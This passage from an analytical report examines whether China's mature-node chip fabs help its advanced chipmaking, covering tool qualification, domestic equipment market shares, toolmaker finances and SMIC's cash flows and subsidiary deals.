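A toolmaker can show in its own laboratory that a machine etches or coats a wafer well, but it needs a working fab to find out whether the machine will keep doing so for years without breaking down or shedding particles. Chinese toolmakers have far more mature production than advanced production in which to test and improve their machines, since advanced chips take up at most a tenth of SMIC's capacity. If machines that improve on mature lines are later used on advanced ones, the mature expansion helps China make advanced chips even if no engineers or imported scanners move between fabs.

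### How a fab tests a new machine

A fab accepts a new machine only after a series of trials known as tool qualification. The toolmaker usually starts by lending a demonstration machine, and the fab often doesn't pay until it accepts the machine. ACM Research, which makes cleaning equipment mainly in Shanghai, has built a "mini line" where customers can try its machines earlier, in fab-like conditions. The company hopes this will shorten qualification, according to MarketBeat.

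At the fab, engineers first run a new machine on test wafers with no chips on them, measuring how evenly it etches or coats each wafer and counting the particles it leaves behind. Then they split a batch of product wafers between the new machine and the one that already does the job, treating all the wafers identically at every other step. A mature chip takes roughly two months to pass through a fab and an advanced one takes three or more, so comparing the yield of finished chips takes at least that long. If the toolmaker has to correct something, the fab repeats the comparison.

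Zhang Rujing, SMIC's founder, recommends first batches of up to 100 wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*. Batches of that size are large enough to reveal a serious fault but not a subtle one. If yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and engineers run 50 wafers on the new machine and 50 on the existing one, the average yields must differ by about 2 points before they can be fairly sure that the new machine is worse. Detecting a difference of half a point takes about 800 wafers on each machine.

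The fab then runs a share of its ordinary orders on the machine while engineers watch for breakdowns and gradual drift. If a fault occurs once every 1,000 hours on average, a 1,000-hour trial has a 37% chance of missing it. Engineers need 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous running, to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Repeat orders need much less testing, and each additional machine produces more data. Ten machines together complete 3,000 hours in under two weeks. AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of etching machines, had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). A fault that occurs once in a million hours would take an average of 114 years to appear in a single chamber. If all 8,800 ran continuously, it would occur in one of them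 about every five days. Fabs can send the toolmaker alarm logs, worn parts and wafer measurements, which its engineers use to redesign whatever fails.

Fabs rarely disclose how long each stage takes. Tom's Hardware puts the whole process at 18 to 24 months for a new etching or deposition machine on a leading-edge line. AMEC's chief executive, Gerald Yin, says even new systems from the largest foreign toolmakers need two to three years of tuning when leading fabs first install them. A new DUV scanner typically needs at least a year of repeated adjustment, according to a Financial Times report cited by TrendForce.

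### Why a mature fab is the easier first customer

The cost of a failed trial depends mostly on how soon the fab notices the fault. At SMIC's recent average revenue, a 12-inch wafer brings in about $2,270, so losing a trial batch of 100 would cost about $230,000. If an etcher that handles 20 wafers an hour ruined all of them for a week before the fab noticed, the loss would be $7.6 million, which may be more than the machine's price. With 7nm wafers at $10,000 each, the same week would cost $34 million.

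These losses can easily outweigh a discount. If a Chinese etcher costs $1 million less than a foreign one, the saving offsets an additional 13% risk of one such week at the mature fab, but only 3% at the advanced fab. SMIC had yield losses in 2025 tied to equipment maintenance and stalled validation, according to Tom's Hardware.

Mature chips also tolerate more variation. A fab can start a new etcher on a coarse layer, where a small error does no harm, and move it to finer layers as the tool improves. Display drivers for cheap devices are good candidates for such trials, but automotive chips are poor ones, even on old processes, because carmakers often insist on approving any significant change to how a fab makes their chips.

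Spare capacity lowers the cost of a trial further, because the trial displaces fewer paying orders. SMIC's utilisation had fallen to 68% in early 2023, but it reported 97% in late 2026, which makes trials more expensive. New fabs partly avoid this problem because they have to qualify every machine anyway and have no established recipe that a Chinese machine must match. Toolmakers therefore gain more from an expanding mature-node industry than from an equally large one that has stopped building fabs.

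### What pushes fabs to accept Chinese machines

For years, these advantages made little difference because Chinese fabs could buy better machines abroad. A former employee of NAURA, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that SMIC had preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance", according to Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The employee said this changed with the 2023 export restrictions. Fabs also worry about equipment they already own. SMIC reportedly has idle foreign machines because it can no longer get spare parts and service on normal terms.

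The Chinese government has reportedly told companies to buy domestic equipment even when it is less advanced than the foreign alternative, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. In December 2025, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that companies seeking state approval to build or expand a fab must prove, through their procurement tenders, that at least half the equipment will be Chinese.

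According to the same people, officials typically reject applications that fall short, but make allowances when supply is limited. They also relax the requirement for advanced lines, because Chinese toolmakers cannot yet supply everything those lines need. Officials prefer a share well above 50% and eventually want 100%. The government has not published the rule, and the industry ministry did not respond to Reuters. TrendForce's Joanne Chiang gave a similar account to Electronics360, saying that the authorities make construction permits for new fabs conditional on a minimum share of domestic equipment. TrendForce also relayed a report that Beijing wants Chinese machines to make up 70% of the equipment used in mature processes by 2027.

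The requirement works much like a condition on a subsidy, because a company without state approval would struggle to get land and capital from local governments.

The reported terms do not specify whether "half" refers to the number of machines or their value. Suppose lithography takes 20% of a fab's equipment budget and the fab imports all of it. To reach 50% by value, the fab would have to buy 62.5% of everything else from Chinese suppliers. In 2025, Chinese suppliers had less than that share of the Chinese market in every main tool type. A fab could reach 50% by number much more easily, by buying many inexpensive Chinese machines alongside a few costly foreign scanners.

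The memory maker YMTC has gone furthest in buying Chinese equipment. Chinese suppliers won more than 50% of the equipment purchases for its third production line, according to Huxiu's *2026年6月三家国产半导体设备公司接连扩张 存储扩产与AI投资驱动景气周期* (2026). *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth fab from Chinese suppliers. But YMTC has been on the Entity List since 2022, so it had a strong reason to buy Chinese equipment with or without a quota.

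### Chinese suppliers' share of each type of tool

The best recent breakdown comes from Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026) at the brokerage Bernstein. In *China Semicap*, they estimate that Chinese companies supplied 21% of China's wafer-processing equipment by value in 2025, up from 16% in 2024. The table combines their figures with others from the same study that Huxiu reported. The growth column shows how much Chinese suppliers' sales rose.

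| Type of tool | Chinese share, 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 39% | 33% |
| Etching | 31% | 37% |
| Cleaning | 29% | 8% |
| Deposition | 27% | 67% |
| Implantation and other doping | 13% | 86% |
| Inspection and measurement | 10% | 63% |
| Coating and developing | 6% | |
| Lithography | Low single digits | |

Other estimates of the total are close. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2% for 2025, up from 8% in 2021. The research firm MIR also estimates 21%, according to iFeng, but puts etching at 37%, up from 10% in 2021. Forecasts vary more. Bernstein expects 43% by 2028, while Yole expects only 39% by 2030.

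A widely quoted figure of 35% is the Chinese share of machines, not of spending. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) traces it to an industry association, which reported a rise from 25% in 2024. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, explains that Chinese machines made up 35% of the machines in fabs but 23% of spending. The 35% more likely covers machines installed during 2025 than every machine in use. A fab with 100 machines, 25 of them Chinese, would have to add 15 more, all Chinese, to raise its overall share to about 35%. If the figure does cover only 2025 installations, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one, partly because the foreign total includes scanners.

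Chinese suppliers do best in mature fabs, at least in etching. According to Tom's Hardware, the consultancy Ijiwei puts their share at 50–60% for etching equipment at mature nodes and more than 80% for machines that strip off used photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for lithography. But in deposition, Ijiwei's mature-node figure of 20–30% is about the same as Bernstein's figure for all nodes, so mature fabs don't seem to be much more willing than others to buy Chinese deposition machines.

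Trade figures confirm that Chinese machines are replacing foreign ones, except in lithography. Three Japanese makers of wafer-processing equipment sold 20% less in China in the year to March 2026, although the whole Chinese equipment market barely changed in 2025, according to iFeng. In the first five months of 2026, China's imports of all chipmaking equipment fell by 12%, but Shanghai's imports of Dutch lithography machines rose by 92%, according to UBS figures cited by Huxiu.

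### Sales, research and competition

NAURA makes the widest range of equipment, including machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and implantation. It was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Piotech specialises in deposition. Huxiu gives the following figures for the first quarter of 2026. Those for ACM Research are for its Shanghai subsidiary.

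| Company | Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| NAURA | 10.3 billion yuan | 26% |
| AMEC | 2.9 billion yuan | 34% |
| ACM Research (Shanghai) | 1.5 billion yuan | 13% |
| Piotech | 1.1 billion yuan | 57% |

ACM Research's slow growth may not last. Its orders rose 105% in the first half of 2026, according to Stock Alarm's record of an investor call.

NAURA spent 7.3 billion yuan (about $1 billion) on research in 2025, or 18% of its revenue. AMEC spent 3.7 billion yuan, or 30%. These are high proportions, but Applied Materials alone spends more than $3 billion a year. Sales in China, including those to mature fabs, help pay for this research, so the mature expansion helps toolmakers financially as well as technically. The scanner maker SMEE and Huawei-backed SiCarrier do not publish comparable figures. SiCarrier showed more than 30 machines at a Shanghai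 trade fair in March 2025 (陈 and 徐, 2025, *SEMICON China 2025 动态跟踪报告*). The machines covered heat treatment and crystal growth, etching, deposition and inspection, and SiCarrier had designed most of them for eventual use at more advanced nodes.

Rising sales have not made the industry much more profitable. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) found that nine of ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9–49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their margins mostly did not improve. ACM Research's gross margin had already fallen from 50.1% to 44.4% in 2025. An analyst at the investment bank Needham blamed a price war among Chinese suppliers.

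Competition also divides field experience among many suppliers. Dozens of companies make similar versions of the same machines, according to Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*. A supplier with ten etchers in use may take ten times as long to discover a fault as one with a hundred. Senior figures from SMIC, YMTC and NAURA have called the industry "small, fragmented, and weak", according to 3DTested's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*. Companies have begun to merge. NAURA bought control of Kingsemi, the main Chinese maker of coating and developing machines, in 2025, and AMEC has bought a polishing company.

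### Which machines have reached advanced lines

TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (April 2026) finds that Chinese toolmakers are progressing steadily at mature nodes and have early machines capable of 7nm work. It also reports that SMEE's i-line scanners have begun to replace foreign ones commercially. These scanners use 365nm light and print features hundreds of nanometres wide, so they suit old processes and the coarsest layers of newer chips. Making them does little to prepare SMEE for immersion lithography, which needs far better lenses and much more accurate alignment. Even in i-line, SMEE had only 4% of the world market in 2024, according to CSET.

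Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest in etching machines. After the first export controls, NAURA said it would prioritize machines for mature processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Chip Industry to Focus on Perfecting Mature Nodes*. By December 2025, NAURA had etchers working at 14nm and was testing others on SMIC's 7nm line, according to Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the 50% requirement had sped up this work.

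The reported dates do not fit neatly with a step-by-step advance from mature to advanced nodes. TrendForce reported in February 2026 that NAURA had begun mass production of 28nm etchers, two months after Reuters described its machines at 14nm. NAURA makes several kinds of etcher, and some may have gone to a 14nm line without first being used for years at 28nm.

AMEC says TSMC's suppliers use its etching technology at nodes from 65nm to 3nm, although TSMC has not confirmed how much. If AMEC is right, it gained some of its advanced experience in the world's best fabs rather than in mature Chinese ones. Other Chinese toolmakers will find this hard to repeat if, as TrendForce expects, American subsidy rules and purchasing bans at major foreign fabs shrink their market abroad.

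| Type of tool | Most advanced use reported |
|---|---|
| Etching | NAURA at 14nm, with trials at 7nm |
| Deposition | AMEC on some advanced processes, Piotech in high-bandwidth memory |
| Implantation | Hwatsing's newest machine in verification |
| Coating and developing | ACM Research machine under evaluation |
| Lithography | SMEE in i-line production, immersion scanners on trial |

Progress in deposition is harder to judge. An AMEC employee told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, in October 2026 that customers had installed its deposition machines on some advanced processes, but did not name them. A Piotech machine for atomic layer deposition passed tests at a leading memory maker and shipped in small numbers in 2025, according to 中国电子报, a Chinese electronics newspaper. Piotech designed it for high-bandwidth memory, the component that Huawei's AI processors reportedly lack.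 Chinese companies still had less than 1% of the world market for atomic layer deposition in 2024, according to CSET.

Hwatsing, which makes polishing tools, says its new ion implanter outperforms foreign rivals. That claim rests on early tests rather than sustained production, because the machine was still being verified in October. Hwatsing expected to place it with a customer by the end of the year. According to MarketBeat, ACM Research delivered a coating and developing machine for evaluation in September 2025 and expected it to qualify for mass production in 2026.

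Lithography remains the largest gap. SMEE makes a 90nm-class scanner, and its 28nm immersion model has reached verification, according to TrendForce. The immersion scanner that SMIC is testing, made by the SiCarrier-linked company Yuliangsheng, resembles an ASML model from 2008. State-affiliated organisations placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total, or an average of $290,000 each. An immersion scanner costs tens of millions of dollars, so most of the orders must have been for parts or much simpler machines.

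### Foreign parts inside Chinese machines

A Chinese machine may still depend on imported pumps, valves, power supplies or sensors. Hwatsing says its implanter has 95.6% domestic content and will reach 100% in 2027. If any parts in the remaining 4.4% are essential, the machine cannot run without them. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that slow component deliveries could delay toolmakers' sales.

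According to index.vn, a Vietnamese site, industry sources say nearly every component now has a Chinese version, but the Chinese versions are not yet as durable or reliable as foreign ones. Durability matters because a machine has many parts. If a machine has 100 essential parts and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. Halving each part's risk lowers that to 39%.

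Mature fabs are a good place to find weak parts because a pump or robot arm wears out in much the same way at 28nm as at 7nm. Toolmakers also get practice by repairing foreign machines. When export restrictions stopped chipmakers such as YMTC from getting Lam's help, NAURA could learn from the worn parts. According to Reuters, it developed electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place, to replace those in its customers' Lam machines.

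Parts makers face the same price pressure as toolmakers. The parts maker 富创精密 (Fortune Precision, 2026) told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that its revenue rose 17% in 2025 but that it made its first annual loss since listing. Cheap parts help toolmakers now, but a supplier that loses money has less to spend on making its parts last longer. According to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness*, China introduced its first national quality standard for chipmaking equipment and components in November 2026, with NAURA leading the work. The industry had previously relied on general manufacturing standards.

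### Do advanced lines now provide the feedback that matters?

TrendForce identifies the lack of a deep feedback loop between toolmakers and fabs as the critical barrier to qualifying Chinese machines for advanced production. Data from mature fabs can only partly make up for this. A toolmaker can find a leaking vacuum seal on a 28nm line, but the transistors made there have no fins, so it learns that its etcher makes fins slightly too narrow only when an advanced fab tests the transistors and is willing to share the results. Advanced lines also have fewer wafers to spare. The 1,600 wafers needed to detect a half-point loss of yield would be a large part of a month's output on the small 7nm line that Hua Hong's group is preparing.

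One objection to the case for mature fabs is that SMIC's advanced lines and the memory makers already give toolmakers this feedback, so further mature expansion adds little. The memory makers are the stronger evidence for this objection. CXMT and YMTC together plan to add capacity for about 150,000 wafers a month in 2026, according to Huxiu, which describes their expansion as the proving ground for Chinese equipment. Chinese machines make up less than 20% of the equipment for CXMT's previous process, but could exceed 40% for the new one. DRAM relies on self-aligned patterning, as 7nm logic does, and etching and deposition account for about half of equipment spending on a DRAM line. A toolmaker whose etchers work well at CXMT therefore gains more relevant experience for advanced logic than one whose etchers make power chips.

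The case is weaker for advanced logic. Lin and colleagues believe that advanced logic accounted for most of the extra equipment demand in China in 2025. Lam's revenue in China rose by 36% that year, while Tokyo Electron's fell by 20% and Applied Materials' by 12%. The analysts attribute Lam's growth to its strong position in advanced logic and to most etchers still being legal to export. Chinese suppliers' etching sales grew by 37%, almost the same rate as Lam's total revenue in China. Many advanced fabs that could still buy the best American etchers evidently did, and Chinese toolmakers learned nothing from those machines. Official leniency towards advanced lines allows these fabs to keep buying American etchers.

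Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that the memory maker YMTC also still depends on foreign equipment for its advanced flash memory, despite its target of 70% domestic tools at the new fab.

How much mature fabs help Chinese toolmakers probably depends on the type of machine. In etching and deposition, Chinese companies already have thousands of chambers in service, and they would learn less from another mature fab than from a few advanced customers. Another mature fab would still bring in revenue, and the 50% requirement ensures that Chinese suppliers get some of it. In implantation, inspection and especially lithography, few Chinese machines are good enough for chipmakers to risk using them on an advanced line, so mature fabs remain the most realistic place to start.

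The Yuliangsheng scanner will be the clearest test of whether mature fabs help Chinese toolmakers improve. SMIC is thought to want it in production in 2027 at 28nm, where small alignment errors do less damage. The Financial Times reported that the eventual aim is to use it to make 7nm chips by multi-patterning. SMIC could use the 28nm line to test whether the scanner's lenses, stages and water supply are reliable before depending on its alignment at 7nm. This would require one cooperative production line and perhaps a few dozen machines, which is far less than a third of the world's mature capacity.

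## Whether mature fabs pay for advanced ones

The last of the four ways mature chips may help advanced ones is financial: a foundry can spend cash from its mature production lines on advanced lines. SMIC is the best test of this argument because it has large mature and advanced businesses, but its accounts give only limited support. In 2025, its operations paid for only 38% of its capital spending. Its newest mature fabs seem to have lost money, while its advanced subsidiary made a profit. Its older mature fabs earn spare cash, but SMIC does not disclose where that cash goes.

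### How SMIC paid for its fabs in 2025

SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports revenue of $9.33 billion and a profit of $0.99 billion. The company spent $8.40 billion on buildings and equipment, mostly to add capacity. Its operations brought in $3.19 billion in cash after $0.77 billion of research spending, so most of the money for buildings and equipment came from other sources, which are listed in the cash flow statement.

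| Source of cash, 2025 | Amount | Compared with capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | $3.19 billion | 38% |
| Withdrawals from deposits and other financial investments, net | $1.98 billion | 24% |
| New capital from minority shareholders | $1.92 billion | 23% |
| Loans and bonds, minus repayments | $0.75 billion | 9% |
| Fall in cash balance | $0.62 billion | 7% |

The sources add up to slightly more than the capital spending because SMIC also made small investments in other companies. Minority shareholders are investors, mostly state funds, that own part of a SMIC subsidiary. Savings (the deposits plus the cash balance) paid for 31% of the spending, far more than new borrowing did.

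Government grants are not listed separately because they are part of operating cash flow. SMIC recorded $473 million of government funding as income in 2025 and probably received nearly all of it in cash that year. Operating cash flow also includes $672 million of interest, mostly from bank deposits. Without the grants and interest, operations would have covered only about a quarter of capital spending.

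But several years together give a better picture than 2025 alone, when SMIC's cash collection was unusually poor. Its stocks of wafers and materials grew, customers owed it more, and it delivered chips that customers had paid for in advance. These and smaller changes reduced operating cash flow by $2.08 billion. Without them, operations would have covered 63% of capital spending.

| Year | Gross margin | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Share covered |
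|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30.8% | $3.01 billion | $4.12 billion | 73% |
| 2022 | 38.0% | $5.35 billion | $6.17 billion | 87% |
| 2023 | 19.3% | $3.36 billion | $7.63 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | 18.0% | $3.18 billion | $7.66 billion | 41% |
| 2025 | 21.0% | $3.19 billion | $8.40 billion | 38% |

Over the five years, SMIC's cash from operations covered 53% of its capital spending. It fell short even in 2022, when the pandemic chip shortage had pushed the company's gross margin to 38%. SMIC's loans grew from $5.7 billion at the end of 2021 to $12.6 billion at the end of 2025.

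Those loans are cheap. SMIC paid an average of 1.74% on $12.1 billion of yuan loans, when China's benchmark one-year lending rate was 3%. The difference is worth about $150 million a year. But SMIC keeps its accounts in dollars, and it spent about the same amount hedging against changes in exchange and interest rates.

### Why a fab can have a thin profit and a strong cash flow

A company that buys a machine spreads the price over the machine's expected life, counting part of it as a cost each year. This yearly charge is called depreciation.

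Suppose a fab buys an etcher for $70 million and depreciates it over seven years, at $10 million a year. If the etcher's share of wafer sales brings in $12 million a year after wages, materials and power, the fab reports a profit of $2 million but collects $12 million in cash. It recovers the $70 million in almost six years. Depreciation ends after the seventh year, so in the eighth the reported profit rises to $12 million, although the cash coming in, before tax, hasn't changed.

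SMIC depreciates its machinery over five to ten years. Its depreciation and similar charges came to $3.81 billion in 2025, nearly four times its profit. These charges will keep growing, because 40% of its buildings and equipment, by value, was still under construction at the end of the year and had not begun to depreciate.

Depreciation is still a real cost, since machines eventually wear out. The argument that mature fabs pay for advanced ones depends on mature machines lasting longer than their depreciation period. A 28nm line can often run for 15 years or more on much of its original equipment. Once the line has paid for itself, its owner can spend most of the cash it generates elsewhere.

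### Cash flow in 2026

SMIC's operations generated $3.21 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. SMIC attributes the improvement to more cash from sales, which came while wafer prices were higher and production lines were full. Its gross margin rose to 29.9% in the third quarter from 22.0% a year earlier, but the company expected 26–28% in the fourth.

Based on iFeng's figures, SMIC's operations brought in $3.70 billion in the second and third quarters combined, and its capital spending was $2.93 billion. Unusually for SMIC, the cash from operations paid for all of its construction and equipment, with nearly $0.8 billion left over.

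SMIC also put $2.26 billion into associates, which are companies it can influence but does not control, during those six months. That was almost three times its surplus from operations, and it had put in only $0.13 billion in all of 2025. iFeng points out that the third-quarter announcement does not name the recipients. Some of SMIC's associates are investment funds, so the money could have gone to chipmakers, toolmakers or neither. Until SMIC names the recipients, outsiders cannot tell whether its best cash flow in years is helping to pay for advanced chips.

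### The purchase of SMIC North

On 29 December 2025 SMIC settled the terms of two large deals, one for a mature subsidiary and one for its advanced subsidiary. In the first, it agreed to buy the 49% of SMIC North that it did not own. Caixin's *SMIC Buys Out Chip Unit For $5.8 Billion in Consolidation Push* (2025) gives the price as 40.6 billion yuan, which SMIC would pay with about 547 million new shares at 74.2 yuan each. That valued the whole subsidiary at nearly 82.9 billion yuan, about twice its book value. The first phase of the Big Fund owned 32% of SMIC North, and four Beijing investment bodies owned the other 17%.

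A committee of the Shanghai Stock Exchange approved the share issue on 11 May 2026 and passed it to the securities regulator, according to Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A in China's Wafer Foundry* (2026). Based on its balance sheet, SMIC appears to have completed the purchase by the end of June. Equity belonging to SMIC's own shareholders rose by $3.7 billion in six months, and only $0.7 billion came from profit. The remaining $3.0 billion is close to the book value of the 49% stake.

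SMIC North is a mature-node business. It mainly runs 28nm to 65nm processes, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026). A summary on Caixin's page gives a range of 24nm to 65nm and a capacity of more than 70,000 wafers a month. The 24nm figure may refer to a flash memory process that SMIC has offered. Neither range includes anything at 16/14nm or below.

SMIC North's profit rose from 0.59 billion yuan in 2023 to 1.68 billion in 2024, and it earned another 1.54 billion in the first eight months of 2025. TrendForce explains that the subsidiary opened its first lines in 2013 and 2014 and others after 2016, so much of its equipment had finished depreciating by 2024 or 2025. TrendForce expects annual profits above 3–4 billion yuan within the next three years. Even 4 billion yuan, or about $570 million, would be only 7% of what SMIC spent on buildings and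 equipment in 2025.

The end of depreciation raises SMIC North's profit, but its lines were already producing the cash. TrendForce confuses the two when it describes the deal as a way to capture a "depreciation dividend" and use the cash that old lines release. SMIC already controlled the subsidiary before the deal and counted all of its cash flow in the group's accounts. SMIC paid in shares, so the purchase brought no new money into either company.

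The deal did change who is entitled to SMIC North's cash. Before it, 49% of any dividend from the subsidiary would have gone to the other owners. Now SMIC can take all of it and spend it anywhere in the group. That makes it easier to use the cash for advanced production, but doesn't show that SMIC has done so.

A more immediate effect is on SMIC's reported earnings. The new shares increase SMIC's share count by about 7%. If SMIC had owned all of SMIC North throughout 2025, the profit belonging to its shareholders would have been about 23% higher.

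Industry analysts cited by TrendForce say that SMIC can use cash from SMIC North to fill investment gaps at its new fabs. The examples are SMIC Beijing and SMIC Oriental, which are building mature fabs in Beijing and in Shanghai's Lingang district, so on this account older mature fabs would pay for new mature ones.

### The capital increase at SMIC South

The second deal raised $7.78 billion for SMIC South, which Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026) identifies as the subsidiary that runs the 7nm process. SMIC gives each investor's stake before and after the deal but not what each one paid. The payments can be calculated from those stakes if every investor paid the same price.

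The deal increased SMIC South's registered capital, the amount on which ownership stakes are based, from $6.50 billion to $10.08 billion. Investors paid $7.78 billion for the additional $3.58 billion of registered capital, or about $2.17 per dollar. SMIC's share of the registered capital rose from $2.50 billion (38.5%) to $4.19 billion (41.6%). At that price, the increase cost SMIC $3.66 billion.

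| Investor | Stake before | Stake after | Payment | Share of new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 38.5% | 41.6% | $3.66 billion | 47% |
| Big Fund, third phase | 0% | 8.4% | $1.83 billion | 24% |
| Shanghai Taixin Dingji | 0% | 5.5% | $1.21 billion | 16% |
| Shanghai IC Fund, second phase | 11.5% | 11.3% | $0.84 billion | 11% |
| Pioneer IC Fund | 0% | 1.1% | $0.23 billion | 3% |
| Big Fund, first and second phases | 37.6% | 24.3% | None | 0% |
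| Shanghai IC Fund, first phase | 12.3% | 7.9% | None | 0% |

One of these payments can be checked elsewhere in SMIC's accounts, which list an $835 million contribution from the second Shanghai fund to a subsidiary in 2025, matching the calculation. TrendForce also lists six state-owned banks as new investors, but they are not among the shareholders in SMIC's report. The banks are shareholders in the third phase of the Big Fund, which probably explains the confusion.

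SMIC's $3.66 billion is the best evidence that the rest of the company supports advanced production. It exceeds the cash that SMIC's operations generated in 2025. But the money may not have come from mature chips. SMIC held $11.9 billion in cash, deposits and similar assets at the end of the year, and it had raised some of that from investors, including about 53 billion yuan in its 2020 share sale in Shanghai. Because SMIC pools money from chip sales, loans and shareholders, no one can trace a particular dollar to its source.

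Some of the new money may not go towards expansion. TrendForce says the money will go mainly towards new technology and extra capacity, but SMIC says the deal will lower SMIC South's debts relative to its assets, which may mean the subsidiary will repay some loans.

### Which subsidiaries make a profit

SMIC does not publish separate accounts for SMIC South. Note 19 of its annual report combines the figures for the five large subsidiaries it only partly owned at the end of 2025. These were SMIC North, SMIC South and the companies responsible for the new mature fabs in Beijing, Lingang and Shenzhen. Together they had revenue of $6.41 billion and a profit of $377 million. Their operations brought in $1.82 billion in cash, and they spent $4.55 billion on investment.

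Minority shareholders received 80% of the subsidiaries' total profit, or $303 million, although they owned at most 61% of any one subsidiary. This can happen only if subsidiaries with large minority stakes made profits and those with small minority stakes made losses. Minority shareholders owned 61% of SMIC South for nearly all of 2025, 49% of SMIC North, and between 30% and 46% of the other three.

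The profit of SMIC South can be estimated from these figures. If SMIC North kept earning at the rate of its first eight months, it made about $320 million in 2025, of which $158 million belonged to minority shareholders. The other four companies then made about $55 million between them, but their minority shareholders were due $145 million. If S is SMIC South's profit in millions of dollars and m is the minority stake in the three companies with new mature fabs,

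0.615 × S + m × (55 − S) = 145

S is about 410 when m is 0.30 and about 770 when m is 0.46. SMIC South therefore seems to have earned between $410 million and $770 million in 2025, while the other three companies together lost between $350 million and $720 million. The same calculation for 2024, for which SMIC North's full-year profit is known, gives SMIC South a profit of at least $330 million.

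Results from the third quarter of 2026 support the same conclusion. According to iFeng, minority shareholders received $223 million of SMIC's $651 million profit. If SMIC wholly owned SMIC North by then, the profitable companies among the other four must have earned at least $370 million in total. These may have included some of the new mature fabs, since the market had improved.

These estimates assume that SMIC divides each subsidiary's profit in proportion to ownership. They also depend on the prices that SMIC's companies charge one another, which are not public.

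The most important gap in SMIC South's profit figures is research. SMIC has a wholly owned research company in Shanghai, and if that company pays to develop the 7nm processes, the figures leave out one of SMIC South's largest costs. SMIC spent $774 million on research in 2025. If all of that had been for SMIC South and charged to it, the subsidiary would at best have broken even. Revenue from mature chips could therefore be subsidizing advanced ones through the research budget, even though SMIC South appears profitable.

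### What SMIC does not disclose

SMIC reports its business as one segment, so it does not split revenue, profit or capital spending between mature and advanced chips. At the end of 2025 it had agreed to buy another $10.7 billion of machinery, up from $6.7 billion a year earlier, and did not say which fabs the machines were for. The parent company had also lent or advanced $8.4 billion to its subsidiaries, without naming the recipients. These internal loans could move money from mature to advanced fabs without any dividend.

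SMIC lists seven research projects, all at 28nm or above, but gives no budget for any of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether advanced processes take a small share of its research spending or most of it.

### Hua Hong and Nexchip

Hua Hong Grace and Nexchip make little besides mature-node chips, and neither has plenty of spare cash, which suggests that mature fabs do not reliably produce it while they are expanding. In 2024 Hua Hong Grace's operations generated roughly $0.5 billion in cash, while it spent about $2.7 billion on buildings and equipment, mostly for its second Wuxi fab. The second phase of the Big Fund and a Wuxi government company own 49% of that fab. Hua Hong Grace also raised 21.2 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in its 2023 Shanghai listing.

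Nexchip's operations generated a little under 3 billion yuan in cash in 2024. Its planned fab for 55,000 wafers a month will reportedly cost 35.5 billion yuan, or about 12 years of cash flow at that rate. The company raised about 10 billion yuan when it listed in Shanghai in 2023, and applied in 2026 to sell more shares in Hong Kong.

SMIC covered 38% of its capital spending with its own money in 2025, and Hua Hong Grace covered less than 20% in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the years differ and Hua Hong Grace was in the most expensive stage of building one large fab. But it suggests that a fast-growing mature foundry needs outside money whether or not it also makes advanced chips.

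### Would the state pay anyway?

One reply to the cross-subsidy argument is that the Chinese government wants advanced chips enough to pay for them itself. The SMIC South deal supports this, since investors other than SMIC provided 53% of the new money, most of it from state funds. The third phase of the Big Fund has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), 13 times the $3.66 billion that SMIC contributed. China is also reportedly preparing to increase advanced output fivefold (Digitimes, February 2026), so the state would probably have covered SMIC's share if SMIC had been unable to pay.

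Mature fabs may still make it easier for the state to pay for advanced ones. State funds are supposed to recover their investments eventually, and the first phase of the Big Fund has passed its normal recovery period and needs to withdraw its money for reuse, according to Minsheng Securities, cited in Caixin's summary. The fund could not easily sell its 32% stake in SMIC North, an unlisted subsidiary of SMIC. Under the SMIC North deal, it exchanges that stake for about 357 million shares in SMIC, which is listed. The shares were worth 26.5 billion yuan at the agreed price and nearly 40 billion yuan at SMIC's closing price on 12 November 2026.

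When the fund sells those shares, the money will go back to the fund's owners, including the finance ministry, which also backs the third phase. Nothing requires them to spend it on advanced chips. But the state can now sell its shares in a mature fab it helped to build, and the proceeds could be far larger than the $1.83 billion that the third phase put into SMIC South.

### Do new mature fabs use up the money?

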